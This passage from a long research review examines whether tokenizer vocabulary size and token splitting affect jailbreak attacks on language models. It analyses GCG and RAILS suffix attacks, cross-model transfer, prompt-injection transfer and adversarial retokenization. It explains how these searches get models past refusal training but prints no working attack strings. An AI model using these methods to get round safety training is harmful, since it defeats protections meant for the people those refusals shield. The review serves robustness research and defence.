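| Qwen 7B | 151,643 | 80.5% | 100% | 22 |

Baichuan2 and Llama 3 have vocabularies of almost the same size, but GCG succeeded on 78% of requests against Baichuan2 and 9% against Llama 3. RAILS needed about a third as many iterations on Llama 3 as on Llama 2, despite choosing its swaps from four times as many tokens. The number of iterations varied a good deal between requests, with a standard deviation of 145 for Llama 2 and 46 for Llama 3, but there is no sign that the larger vocabulary slowed the search.

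The success rates on Llama 3, 92.7% for RAILS and 9.0% for GCG, exaggerate the advantage of RAILS. Nurlanov and colleagues took the GCG rate from earlier work instead of running GCG on that model themselves. It matches the result that Boreiko and colleagues got with 300 requests and the safety prompt. The RAILS rates are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test set of 41 requests.

RAILS also gets more attempts than GCG, which normally submits only its final suffix. Extra attempts raise the success rate even of an attack that seldom works. After the search, RAILS picks 100 candidates from everything it has tried, half for their low loss and half from different stages of the search. It runs them on the source model, uses a classifier to find the ones that work, and tries up to 20 of those in the final attack.

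Nurlanov and colleagues measured how much each part of the method contributes, using Llama 2 7B, 20-token suffixes and about 250,000 evaluations for each attack:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full RAILS | 80 ± 2% |
| One final attempt instead of 20 | 78 ± 3% |
| Without its special loss function | 77 ± 1% |
| Basic random search only | 42 ± 4% |
| GCG | 45 ± 5% |

The basic search did about as well as GCG, so nearly all of RAILS's advantage comes from saving many candidates and checking which ones work. GCG might gain as much from the same selection, but the ablation doesn't include that combination.

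The result also means that the gradient helped very little on Llama 2. If random swaps do as well as swaps from the gradient's shortlist, a less accurate shortlist can't hurt the attack much. However, Llama 2 and Vicuna share the smallest vocabulary of the five models. Repeating the comparison on Llama 3, with the same requests and system prompt for both attacks, would be more informative about vocabulary size. If basic random search clearly beat GCG there, it would suggest that something about Llama 3, possibly its larger vocabulary, makes the gradient misleading.

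Even then, the larger vocabulary would have weakened GCG without making the model much safer, because an attacker who can compute gradients can also read logits and so could switch to random search.

### Newer results for GCG

Two later studies used GCG on AdvBench, the set of harmful requests published with the attack, and had a GPT-4-class model judge the replies. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) attacked five 7B models with 100 requests. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (September 2025) tested three models of different sizes and averaged the results over ten runs. The vocabulary sizes below are approximate.

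| Model | Vocabulary size | GCG success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 40% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Vicuna 7B | 32,000 | 91% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 33,000 | 94% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 100,000 | 11% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,000 | 45% | Eddoubi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 128,000 | 39.9% | *The Resurgence of GCG* |
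| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 152,000 | 62.6% | *The Resurgence of GCG* |
| gpt-oss-20b | 201,000 | 4.0% | *The Resurgence of GCG* |

Large vocabularies don't consistently protect models, though the results for DeepSeek and gpt-oss-20b alone might again suggest that they do. Qwen2.5 7B was no harder to attack than Llama 2 7B, even though its vocabulary is almost five times as large. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier, GCG did better against Qwen3 8B than against Llama 2 7B according to all three judges.

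*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* attributes the decline in attack success across its three models to their increasing size, from 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. But the models also come from three developers, and gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size any more than it can isolate the effect of vocabulary. The success rate also varied with the type of request, rising to 63.4% on Llama 3.2 1B and 12.3% on gpt-oss-20b when the requests asked for harmful code.

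The success rate for Llama 3.2 1B is 39 points higher than the 1% that Boreiko and colleagues found for the same model, even though their search was much longer, with up to 256,000 evaluations compared with 20,000. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Boreiko and colleagues added the safety prompt. Some combination of these choices caused the difference, which is slightly larger than the gap between the average rates for the 32,000-token and 128,000-token models in the first table.

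GCG can also fail in a way that has little to do with the number of tokens. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports using 25 requests to search for one suffix that works for many. On Llama 3.1 8B, replies to new requests averaged a StrongREJECT score of 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, the scores stayed below 0.05 even for the requests used in the search. With the suffixes, the Qwen models complied but answered about something else, such as fitness tips.

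The newest model in these comparisons is gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025. None of the comparisons includes Qwen3.8 or Gemma 4, which have some of the largest vocabularies listed earlier.

### How much success varies when the tokenizer stays the same

Llama 2 7B is the most heavily tested model, so its results give an idea of how much a success rate depends on the experiment. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five published success rates for GCG against it on AdvBench: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. The rates span 64 points, even though the model and its vocabulary were the same each time.

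Attack success depends partly on the search procedure. Xiao and colleagues raised GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 43.7% to 78.7% by dividing the same 500 steps differently. Instead of one long run, they made ten runs of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising suffixes for another 50 steps each. *SlotGCG* (2026) can insert adversarial tokens at different places in the prompt, not only at the end, which raised the success rate from 52% to 80% on Llama 2 7B and from 58% to 78% on Llama 2 13B.

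The best position for adversarial tokens depends on the model. When Eddoubi and colleagues optimised the tokens as a prefix instead of a suffix, the attack success rate rose from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5 7B but fell from 94% to 71% on Mistral 7B. The gap between these models would therefore be 49 percentage points in a study that used only suffixes, but 11 in one that used only prefixes.

Model size also affects attack success, though not consistently. Howe and colleagues used GCG to attack Pythia models of ten sizes, all with the same tokenizer and similar training data. The models were classifiers, so an attack succeeded if it made a model change a correct answer. On film reviews, the median success rate was almost 100% for the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, and under 20% for the largest, with about 12 billion. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier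 to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly mixed. But when Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests, robustness increased steadily with model size. They think this is because the chat models had safety training, and larger models need fewer examples to learn from it.

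Training a model on attacks has a much larger effect. On several tasks, five rounds of this adversarial training cut GCG's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) reports the same pattern in three models that classify film reviews. The last column shows results after training the model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations.

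| Model | Approximate vocabulary size | Random suffixes, no defence | GCG, no defence | GCG after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 50,000 | 73% | 97% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 93% | 97% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 152,000 | 98% | 99% | 10% |

These three models had been fine-tuned for the same task and had no defence, and GCG succeeded against them almost every time. Repeatedly trying random suffixes worked better on the models with larger vocabularies, although those models are also bigger and come from other developers. Because GCG's success rate was near its maximum, a small protective effect of the vocabulary could easily go unnoticed. Still, adversarial training reduced the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 97% to 2% without changing the tokenizer.

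### The missing experiment

To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers would need to attack models that differ only in their tokenizers. No published study appears to have done this, but *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) provides fourteen suitable models. They have the same architecture, data sources and training settings, but each has a different tokenizer. A token that appears in several vocabularies starts training with the same embedding in each of those models. The vocabularies range from 259 entries to more than 256,000, and each model has about a billion parameters apart from its embeddings.

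Altıntaş and colleagues tested these models on ordinary disturbances, such as typing errors, missing accents and look-alike characters. They did not test optimised attacks, and a model that handles typing errors well can still be easy to attack. The models had also not been trained to refuse requests, so there were no refusals for a jailbreak to bypass.

In a suitable experiment, researchers would first give all fourteen models the same instruction and refusal training. Before any attack, they would check that the models refuse about equally often and are about equally capable. They would then run GCG and a random search without a template, using the same requests, judge and computing budget for every model. Each candidate suffix would also have to produce the same tokens after being decoded to text and tokenized again.

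A few details could spoil the comparison:

- **Suffix length.** Twenty tokens are twenty bytes for the model with 259 entries and far more text for the others. The researchers should run the attacks once with equal numbers of tokens and once with equal numbers of bytes.
- **Training text.** Every TokSuite model trained on about 100 billion tokens. That came to roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text, which could serve as a check.
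- **Model size.** In a model this small, a vocabulary of 256,000 needs about as many parameters for its embeddings as the rest of the model contains.
- **Other features of the tokenizer.** The fourteen tokenizers also differ in their algorithms, training text and rules for cutting text into chunks.

To isolate the effect of vocabulary size, researchers could train one BPE tokenizer with 256,000 entries and cut its list of merges short to get smaller versions. Each smaller vocabulary would then be a subset of the larger ones. Meister has already trained models that differed only in their tokenizers, but she varied the tokenizers' algorithm, training text and chunking rules, and measured the models' ability rather than their resistance to attack.

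The experiment would need about 700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect in the bad case worked out earlier, where a larger vocabulary lowered GCG's success rate by only about seven percentage points. Using the same requests for every model would reduce that number. More requests would not average out chance differences in refusal training, so the researchers would also have to repeat that training several times for each tokenizer.

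The experiment would take fewer resources if the researchers skipped the refusal training and turned the models into classifiers, as Howe and colleagues did. GCG succeeded almost every time against the three undefended classifiers in the last table, so success rates alone might not reveal differences between the models. The researchers could instead measure how much computation GCG needs to reach a given success rate, say 50%. If larger vocabularies hinder the search, that amount should rise with vocabulary size.

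## Transfer between models with different tokenizers

When an attacker optimises a prompt on one model and sends it to another, the target model often has a different tokenizer and so receives different tokens from the ones the attacker chose. If this mismatch made most attacks fail, a developer could gain some protection by using a tokenizer that no open-weight model shares.

### Optimising one text against several models

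Attackers often optimise a prompt against several source models at once, because a prompt that works on three models seems more likely to work on a fourth. If the models share a tokenizer, GCG can add their gradient tables, as described earlier. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* gives several versions of Vicuna as an example. It limits the magnitude of each table before adding them so that no one model dominates the sum.

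When two models use different tokenizers, the columns of their tables don't match. An attacker could pair up the tokens that both vocabularies contain, but the rows still wouldn't match, because each row belongs to one position in the suffix. If Llama 2 splits a suffix into 20 tokens and Qwen splits it into 21, the twelfth token may cover different characters in each model.

The loss is easier to combine because it is a single number for each model. RAILS, the random search described earlier, uses only losses, so Nurlanov and colleagues could run it against models with different vocabularies. The search changes a token at random and turns the suffix back into text. Each source model's own tokenizer then splits that text, and the program adds up the losses:

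L(text) = Σ w_j · L_j(text as split by tokenizer j)

The search adjusts the weights w_j to favour models that the attack has not yet beaten. Suppose one suffix has a loss of 0.5 on Llama 2 and 3.0 on Qwen, and another has 1.5 on both. With equal weights of 0.5, the second suffix has the lower weighted loss, at 1.5 compared with 1.75. If only Llama 2 remains unbeaten and the weights shift to 0.8 for Llama 2 and 0.2 for Qwen, the first suffix has the lower weighted loss, at 1.0 compared with 1.5.

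Nurlanov and colleagues are only partly right that gradient-based attacks can hardly do this. GCG chooses from its shortlist of candidates by their exact loss, so an attacker could take the shortlist from one model and score the resulting texts on all of them. Hayase and colleagues did something close to this in 2024, when their attack on GPT-3.5 screened candidates on Mistral 7B.

### The RAILS transfer results

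Nurlanov and colleagues optimised suffixes on four open-weight models, individually and in combination, and tested them on three closed models: the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024. As in their direct attacks, they tried up to 20 suffixes per request, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well a single suffix transfers.

Every transfer rate reported for RAILS is a multiple of 1/41, as are the success rates of the direct attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which uses the same benchmark, counts 41 standard requests in the validation set and 159 in the test set. (*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, gives 40 for the validation set.) The transfer rates therefore almost certainly come from the 41 validation requests, which the benchmark provides for developing attacks. The table adds the number of successes each rate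 implies.

| Source models | Different tokenizers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1 | 51.2% (21) | 9.8% (4) | 4.9% (2) |
| Qwen | 1 | 70.7% (29) | 9.8% (4) | 22.0% (9) |
| Llama 2 | 1 | 68.3% (28) | 14.6% (6) | 31.7% (13) |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 51.2% (21) | 14.6% (6) | 22.0% (9) |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna | 1 | 70.7% (29) | 12.2% (5) | 34.1% (14) |
| Vicuna + Qwen | 2 | 78.0% (32) | 12.2% (5) | 34.1% (14) |
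| Llama 2 + Qwen | 2 | 78.0% (32) | 14.6% (6) | 46.3% (19) |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna + Qwen | 2 | 82.9% (34) | 12.2% (5) | 51.2% (21) |
| Llama 3 + Vicuna + Qwen | 3 | 61.0% (25) | 22.0% (9) | 41.5% (17) |

The paper's headline rates for RAILS are 82.9% on GPT-3.5, 22.0% on GPT-4 and 51.2% on Gemini, compared with 53.5%, 19.5% and 12.5% for GCG. No single set of source models achieved all three RAILS rates. The GPT-4 rate comes from the combination with Llama 3, and the other two from the combination with Llama 2, which reached only 12.2% on GPT-4, below GCG's rate. The GCG rates also seem to come from a different set of requests, since no whole number of successes out of 41 gives 12.5%.

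### Is the tokenizer the key driver?

Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that cross-tokenizer optimisation is "the key driver of transferability". Their main evidence is that the success rate on GPT-4 rose from 12.2% to 22.0% when Llama 3 replaced Llama 2 among the source models. But the same swap lowered the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 82.9% to 61.0% and on Gemini from 51.2% to 41.5%. Across the three targets, successes fell from 60 to 51 out of 123, although the source models now had three tokenizers instead of two.

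GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer, so they receive each suffix as the same tokens. If the swap had helped by making suffixes robust to how GPT-4 splits text, it should have helped on GPT-3.5 too.

The increase on GPT-4 is only four requests, from five successes to nine. The 95% confidence intervals, about 5% to 26% and 12% to 37%, overlap a good deal. Both combinations faced the same requests, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but still too imprecise to establish a difference. Even if the two combinations disagreed on only four requests, all in favour of Llama 3, chance would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. The drop of four on Gemini is equally weak evidence. The drop of nine on GPT-3.5 is harder to attribute to chance, and it counts against the claim.

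Some other rows allow a cleaner comparison because Llama 2 and Vicuna share a tokenizer. Adding Vicuna to Llama 2 changed the number of successes on the three targets by +1, −1 and +1, while adding Qwen changed it by +4, 0 and +6. This fits the claim that a second tokenizer helps. However, the choice of second model hardly mattered when the first was Vicuna, as Llama 2 added 8, 1 and 12 successes and Qwen added 11, 1 and 12.

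A simpler explanation is that Llama 2 and Qwen are better source models than Vicuna. On Gemini, suffixes from Llama 2 alone succeeded on 13 requests and those from Vicuna alone on two, although the two models split every suffix identically. Llama 2 has much stronger refusal training, and a suffix that overcomes it may be more effective in general. The searches against several models also ran longer, for 600 to 1,000 iterations compared with 400 to 600 for a single model. Isolating the tokenizer's effect would require comparing equally large groups of equally resistant source models, with and without a shared tokenizer, over the same number of iterations.

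### Overlap between vocabularies and between suffixes

Nurlanov and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the tokens themselves. For Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen, Baichuan2, Gemini and the two GPT models, they calculated what share of one vocabulary's tokens also appears in another. The share depends on the direction of the comparison, since Qwen's vocabulary contains 60% of Llama 2's tokens but Llama 2's contains only 11% of Qwen's. The average over all pairs is 49.0%.

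Nurlanov and colleagues then measured token overlap for the optimised suffixes. If one tokenizer splits "lowest" into "low" and "est" and another splits it into "low", "e" and "st", the overlap is one in two tokens for the first tokenizer and one in three for the second. The average overlap was 84.0% for suffixes optimised on several models and 81.1% for those optimised on one. The researchers take this as confirmation that optimising on several models finds patterns that survive a change of tokenizer.

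Ordinary text might also produce the difference between 49.0% and 84.0%. The 49.0% figure gives every vocabulary entry the same weight, including rare Chinese or Thai words that only one tokenizer has. Suffixes consist largely of English word pieces and punctuation, which nearly every vocabulary contains. Even the single-model suffixes, which were not optimized for transfer, reached 81.1%. The overlap for random suffixes or plain English sentences would be a better baseline than 49.0%.

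Most of the 2.9-point gap between the two kinds of suffix comes from Baichuan2, which was neither a source nor a target in the transfer tests. Without Baichuan2, the averages are 88.9% and 87.9%.

Overlap also predicts transfer poorly. Llama 3's vocabulary contains practically all of GPT-4's tokens, and the two tokenizers agree on 99% to 100% of the tokens in the suffixes. Llama 2 and GPT-4 agree on 79% to 86%, depending on the direction and the kind of suffix. But suffixes from each Llama model succeeded on six requests against GPT-4, and against GPT-3.5 those from Llama 2 succeeded on 28 requests and those from Llama 3 on 21.

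### Transfer between models that share a tokenizer

If tokenizer mismatch were the main obstacle, suffixes should transfer well between models that share a tokenizer. Eddoubi and colleagues tested GCG suffixes from each of their five 7B models on the other four, with 100 requests. The table shows success rates with the suffix in its usual place at the end of the prompt. Only Llama 2 and Vicuna share a tokenizer.

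| Optimised on | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
| Mistral | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama 2 | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

Suffixes from Vicuna never worked on Llama 2. Llama 2's suffixes worked on Vicuna 24% of the time, about as often as DeepSeek's did, and transferred better to Mistral, which, unlike Vicuna, has a different tokenizer from Llama 2. The success rate depended far more on the target model than on the source. Suffixes from every model sometimes worked on Mistral and Vicuna, perhaps partly because these two would have complied with some of the requests without a suffix, while only Llama 2's own suffixes worked on Llama 2.

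Llama 2 and Vicuna share a tokenizer, so the tokenizer can't explain why suffixes transfer better in one direction than the other. The asymmetry fits a pattern in which suffixes from a model with strong refusal training work on a model with weaker refusal training, but seldom the reverse.

Hayase and colleagues found that transfer was even worse when they tried to make models output exact harmful strings, which is harder than getting them to comply. GCG prompts optimised on either the 7B or the 13B version of Vicuna 1.3 never worked on the other. The two versions have the same tokenizer and developer, and differ mainly in size.

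### Suffix length

Nurlanov and colleagues varied the length of the suffixes they optimised on Llama 2. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. They suggest that long suffixes overfit, either to how Llama 2 distributes its attention or to quirks of its tokenization.

The tokenizer could well affect how well a suffix transfers. When the GPT tokenizer splits a suffix from a single-model attack, about 14% of the suffix's Llama 2 tokens are lost. At that rate, a 20-token suffix loses about three tokens and a 60-token suffix loses about eight. Losing eight could do more damage than losing three if the suffix depends on most of its tokens working together.

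But a longer suffix also gives the search more freedom to exploit quirks of the source model, which would hurt transfer even if the target split the text identically. Long gibberish may also interfere with a model's processing of the request, or make a model trained on such attacks more likely to refuse. The experiment can't separate these effects from tokenization, because both targets have different tokenizers from Llama 2. If short suffixes also transferred better to Vicuna, which shares Llama 2's tokenizer, tokenization could not be the reason.

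### Transfer and the refusal direction

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, October 2025) offers a different account of transfer, based on what a suffix does inside the model after tokenization. It builds on earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt, largely controls whether it refuses. To find this direction, researchers average the activations for a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations for a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, and removing it from those for a harmful prompt makes refusal less likely.

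Ball and colleagues use three measures based on this direction:

- **Refusal connectivity** is how far the request, without any suffix, already points along the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is how much the suffix reduces that number.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

Suppose a model has only two activations and its refusal direction is (1, 0). If a request produces (5, 1) and the same request with a suffix produces (2, 5), the connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

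They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not optimised for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. They also fitted a regression that predicts success from the three measures together.

Suffix push was the strongest predictor of success in three of the four models. With the other measures at their average, an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen2.5, 37 in Llama 2 and 3 in Llama 3.2. In Vicuna it multiplied them by about 31, but connectivity was an even stronger predictor. High connectivity made a request harder to jailbreak in every model, although the effect in Llama 3.2 could be due to chance. The orthogonal shift had a weaker effect, which was positive in two models and negative in the other two. Similarity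 in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other.

Ball and colleagues also ran interventions to test whether these relationships were more than correlations. First they had Vicuna rephrase the requests. Versions that pointed further along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 in Qwen2.5 and −0.18 in Llama 3.2). Then they changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 so that it also rewarded push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below the starting point at the two strongest. Rewarding orthogonal shift instead raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7%, in a smaller test with 2,000 combinations per setting. These gains are large relative to the very low starting rates, but they would probably shrink somewhat in a repeat, because the best result of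 six is partly due to luck.

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model, so the tokenizer was constant. Suffixes still differed greatly in how well they transferred, and the three measures explained at least half of the variation in three of the four models. Much of what makes a suffix transferable is therefore unrelated to a change of tokenizer.

The evidence on transfer between models is more limited. Ball and colleagues tested only Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. For suffixes going from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, push and connectivity had the same kind of effect as within Qwen2.5. In the other direction, so few suffixes worked that the regression detected no effect. The two models have different tokenizers, and the study didn't control for this by including a pair of models that share one.

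The tokenizer could still affect transfer if the refusal-direction account is correct. If the target splits a suffix differently, the suffix may push less, and this would appear in the regression as an effect of push. Researchers could check this by measuring a suffix's push on the target twice, once with the source's token boundaries and once with the target's own. A large drop with the target's boundaries would mean that the tokenizer affects transfer by changing the push.

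### Transfer to newer models

The closed models in the RAILS study date from 2023 and 2024. In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues reported transfer to a somewhat newer one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as well as to GPT-3.5 and five open-weight models. They optimised suffixes on Llama 2 alone, so the search used only one tokenizer. Ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded on 44.8% of 200 HarmBench requests against Gemini and 43.3% against GPT-3.5, close to the 43.7% on Llama 2 itself. Among the open-weight models, success rates were similar on Vicuna (73.8%), which shares Llama 2's tokenizer, and on Qwen2 (72.2%) and Mistral (79.0%), which don't. The rate on Gemma 7B was only 5.8%.

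Their improved search, which divides the steps among several short runs, raised the rate on GPT-3.5 to 80.5%, still with Llama 2 as the only source model. RAILS combined three source models and reached 82.9% on a slightly older version of GPT-3.5. The two experiments used different requests and numbers of attempts, but an attacker can evidently achieve high transfer without optimising across tokenizers.

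The suffixes may not be the only reason the attacks succeed, however. Xiao and colleagues' prompts also tell the model how to begin its reply, and the paper gives no success rate for that instruction without a suffix. Suffixes optimised on Yi-1.5 9B worked on 6.5% of requests against Llama 2, while those optimised on Llama 2 worked on 49.8% against Yi-1.5 9B. The same asymmetry appears between Vicuna and Llama 2.

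Suffixes transferred much less well to the strongest models of 2025. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In their tests, an assistant model reads an email or file containing an attacker's instruction, and the attack succeeds if the model carries out the instruction, for example by sending a message. They used GCG to optimise 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it on Qwen3-4B, then tried the injections that had worked there at least once on seven other models. They optimised the "universal" injections in the table over many tasks at once.

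| Target | Optimised for one task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Transfer is moderate within the Qwen family and almost absent outside it, as we would expect if a tokenizer mismatch protected models against transferred attacks. But the Qwen models also share a developer, much of their training data and their style of safety training, and any of these could explain the result equally well.

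The targets outside the family are also harder to attack by any method. Hofer and colleagues also ran TAP, an attack in which another language model writes and revises the injection in ordinary language. TAP can query the target directly, so it doesn't depend on transfer or on matching token boundaries. It succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B and under 5% against GPT-5. Since TAP rarely succeeds against GPT-5 despite querying it directly, suffixes from a small Qwen model would probably fail there even if the two models had the same tokenizer. A more informative target would be a model that another developer trained from scratch with Qwen's tokenizer and that is about as vulnerable to TAP as Qwen3-4B.

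## Experiments that change only how a text is split

In the comparisons between models, something besides the token boundaries always changed, such as the training or the text itself. Researchers can avoid this by giving one model the same text twice, split into different tokens each time. If the model refuses one version and complies with the other, the split must be the cause.

### One text, many token sequences

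Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin". Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck point out in *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) that the tokenizer's vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which together spell the same word.

Longer words can be split in more ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* uses "revolution" as an example, with a small vocabulary that contains each individual letter, the pieces "re", "ol" and "ution", and the whole word. The canonical tokenization is the whole word as one token. In the other splits, "re" can be one token or two, "ol" one or two, and "ution" one or five, while "v" is always one token. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 other splits, or nine in total.

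Every additional word multiplies the total, so a text of ten such words has 9^10 splits, about 3.5 billion. A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap may or may not be a token boundary, so there are up to 2^(n−1) splits. Real vocabularies lack most of the possible pieces, so the actual number is smaller, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Geh and colleagues measure how far a split is from the canonical one by counting the new tokens in it. The split into "Peng" and "uin" has a distance of 2 because both tokens are new. The number of splits is greatest at a distance of about half the text's length in characters, so a split picked uniformly at random is usually far from the canonical one and has many short pieces.

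### Comprehension outlasts refusal

Chat models train almost entirely on canonical tokens, so they could easily have failed to understand text split any other way. To test this, Geh and colleagues wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, and drew 128 random splits of each question at each distance from the canonical split. They used Llama 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 7B, three small open-weight models from 2024. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew.

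They then did the same with a harmful request, for malware that would damage a bank. At each distance they drew 16 splits, generated 32 replies to each, and graded the replies with StrongREJECT. Replies to the canonical split tended to score lowest, meaning they were the safest. OLMo 2's scores kept rising with distance, while Llama 3's rose and then fell, perhaps because the model could no longer process the request accurately enough to give a useful answer. This part of the study used only one request, so the curves could look different for others.

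Geh and colleagues attribute the gap between comprehension and refusal to the different amounts of data used in pretraining and safety training. Pretraining uses enormous amounts of text, in which misspellings and rare words expose the model to many word fragments. Safety training comes later and uses far less data, so the model may learn to refuse a request only when it is split into its usual tokens.

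The choice of token to split also matters. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) took twenty harmless sentences and tried all 526 ways of splitting a single token in two. For each split, they measured the probability that the base version of OLMo 2 7B assigned to a fixed continuation. The typical split had little effect, and 39% of splits made the continuation more likely. But in a sentence about a canyon, splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" made the continuation about 56 times less likely.

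Splitting more tokens made the continuation less likely in every sentence, but at very different rates. The number of splits explained 36% of the variation, the sentence a further 43%, and the choice of splits the remaining 21%. An attacker who searches for a good split may therefore do better than one who splits at random.

### Searching for a harmful split

Geh and colleagues call such a search adversarial tokenization. It starts from one split of the request, tries others that differ from it by two new tokens, and keeps whichever makes a compliant opening to the model's reply most likely. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients. The vocabulary matters less directly than in a suffix search such as GCG, which can put any of the |V| tokens in any position, because this search can only use tokens that spell part of the request.

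The table gives average StrongREJECT scores on AdvBench, which range from 0 for a refusal or useless reply to 1 for a fully useful one. The AutoDAN attack evolves text to put before and after the request, and the FFA attack wraps the request in a fixed, misleading template.

| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (canonical tokens) | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| GCG | 0.073 | 0.170 | 0.044 |
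| AutoDAN | 0.060 | 0.429 | 0.239 |
| FFA | 0.022 | 0.109 | 0.447 |
| Retokenization | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.214 |
| GCG and retokenization | 0.113 | 0.167 | 0.236 |
| AutoDAN and retokenization | 0.099 | 0.390 | 0.670 |

On Llama 3, retokenization raised the score twelvefold and did nearly four times as well as GCG. The comparison somewhat favours retokenization, because Geh and colleagues ran GCG for 100 steps instead of the usual 500. On Gemma 2, retokenization did slightly worse than GCG and much worse than AutoDAN. On a second set of harmful requests, it scored only 0.104 on Gemma 2, compared with 0.385 for GCG. The three models differ in their tokenizers, size and safety training, so these results can't show which difference made Gemma 2 more resistant.

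Adding a GCG suffix to the retokenized request lowered Llama 3's score from 0.275 to 0.113. Geh and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's safety training included known jailbreaks, which would make gibberish a warning sign. This agrees with Boreiko and colleagues' explanation for GCG's poor results on Llama 3.1. But the attacker optimised the suffix and the split separately, so the score may have fallen because the two interfered with each other.

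### Who can choose the tokens

This attack works only if the attacker can send token IDs to the model, because a service that accepts only text splits every message canonically. Geh and colleagues also consider an attacker who intercepts a harmless question and appends retokenized instructions, but that attacker must also insert tokens rather than text.

A service that does accept token numbers could convert them to text and tokenize the text again. This would undo the attack, but it would also alter some legitimate inputs, because different tokens can decode to the same string. Gemma 2 has 8,381 such pairs, including two tokens for the letter "q". Models that read text one byte at a time don't face the problem, since each text has only one possible split.

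Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use the attack, but they have little need for it because, as *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* notes, they could remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning. The attack therefore matters most for services that accept token IDs without releasing the weights.

On such a service, an attacker could succeed even without seeing the model's probabilities. When Wolf and colleagues split harmful requests at random, adding 21 to 40 tokens to each, OLMo 2 7B gave an unsafe reply in 22.8% of attempts, compared with none for the canonical split. The search, which optimised the split, raised the rate to 40.0%.

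People who can only send text can still change how a word is split by misspelling it. When Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each harmful request, the share of OLMo 2's replies that were unsafe rose from 0 to 19.5%. This experiment isolates the effect of tokenization less well, because the text changes too. But it suggests that a text-only interface doesn't fully protect a model whose refusals depend on familiar tokens.

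### Random splitting as a defence

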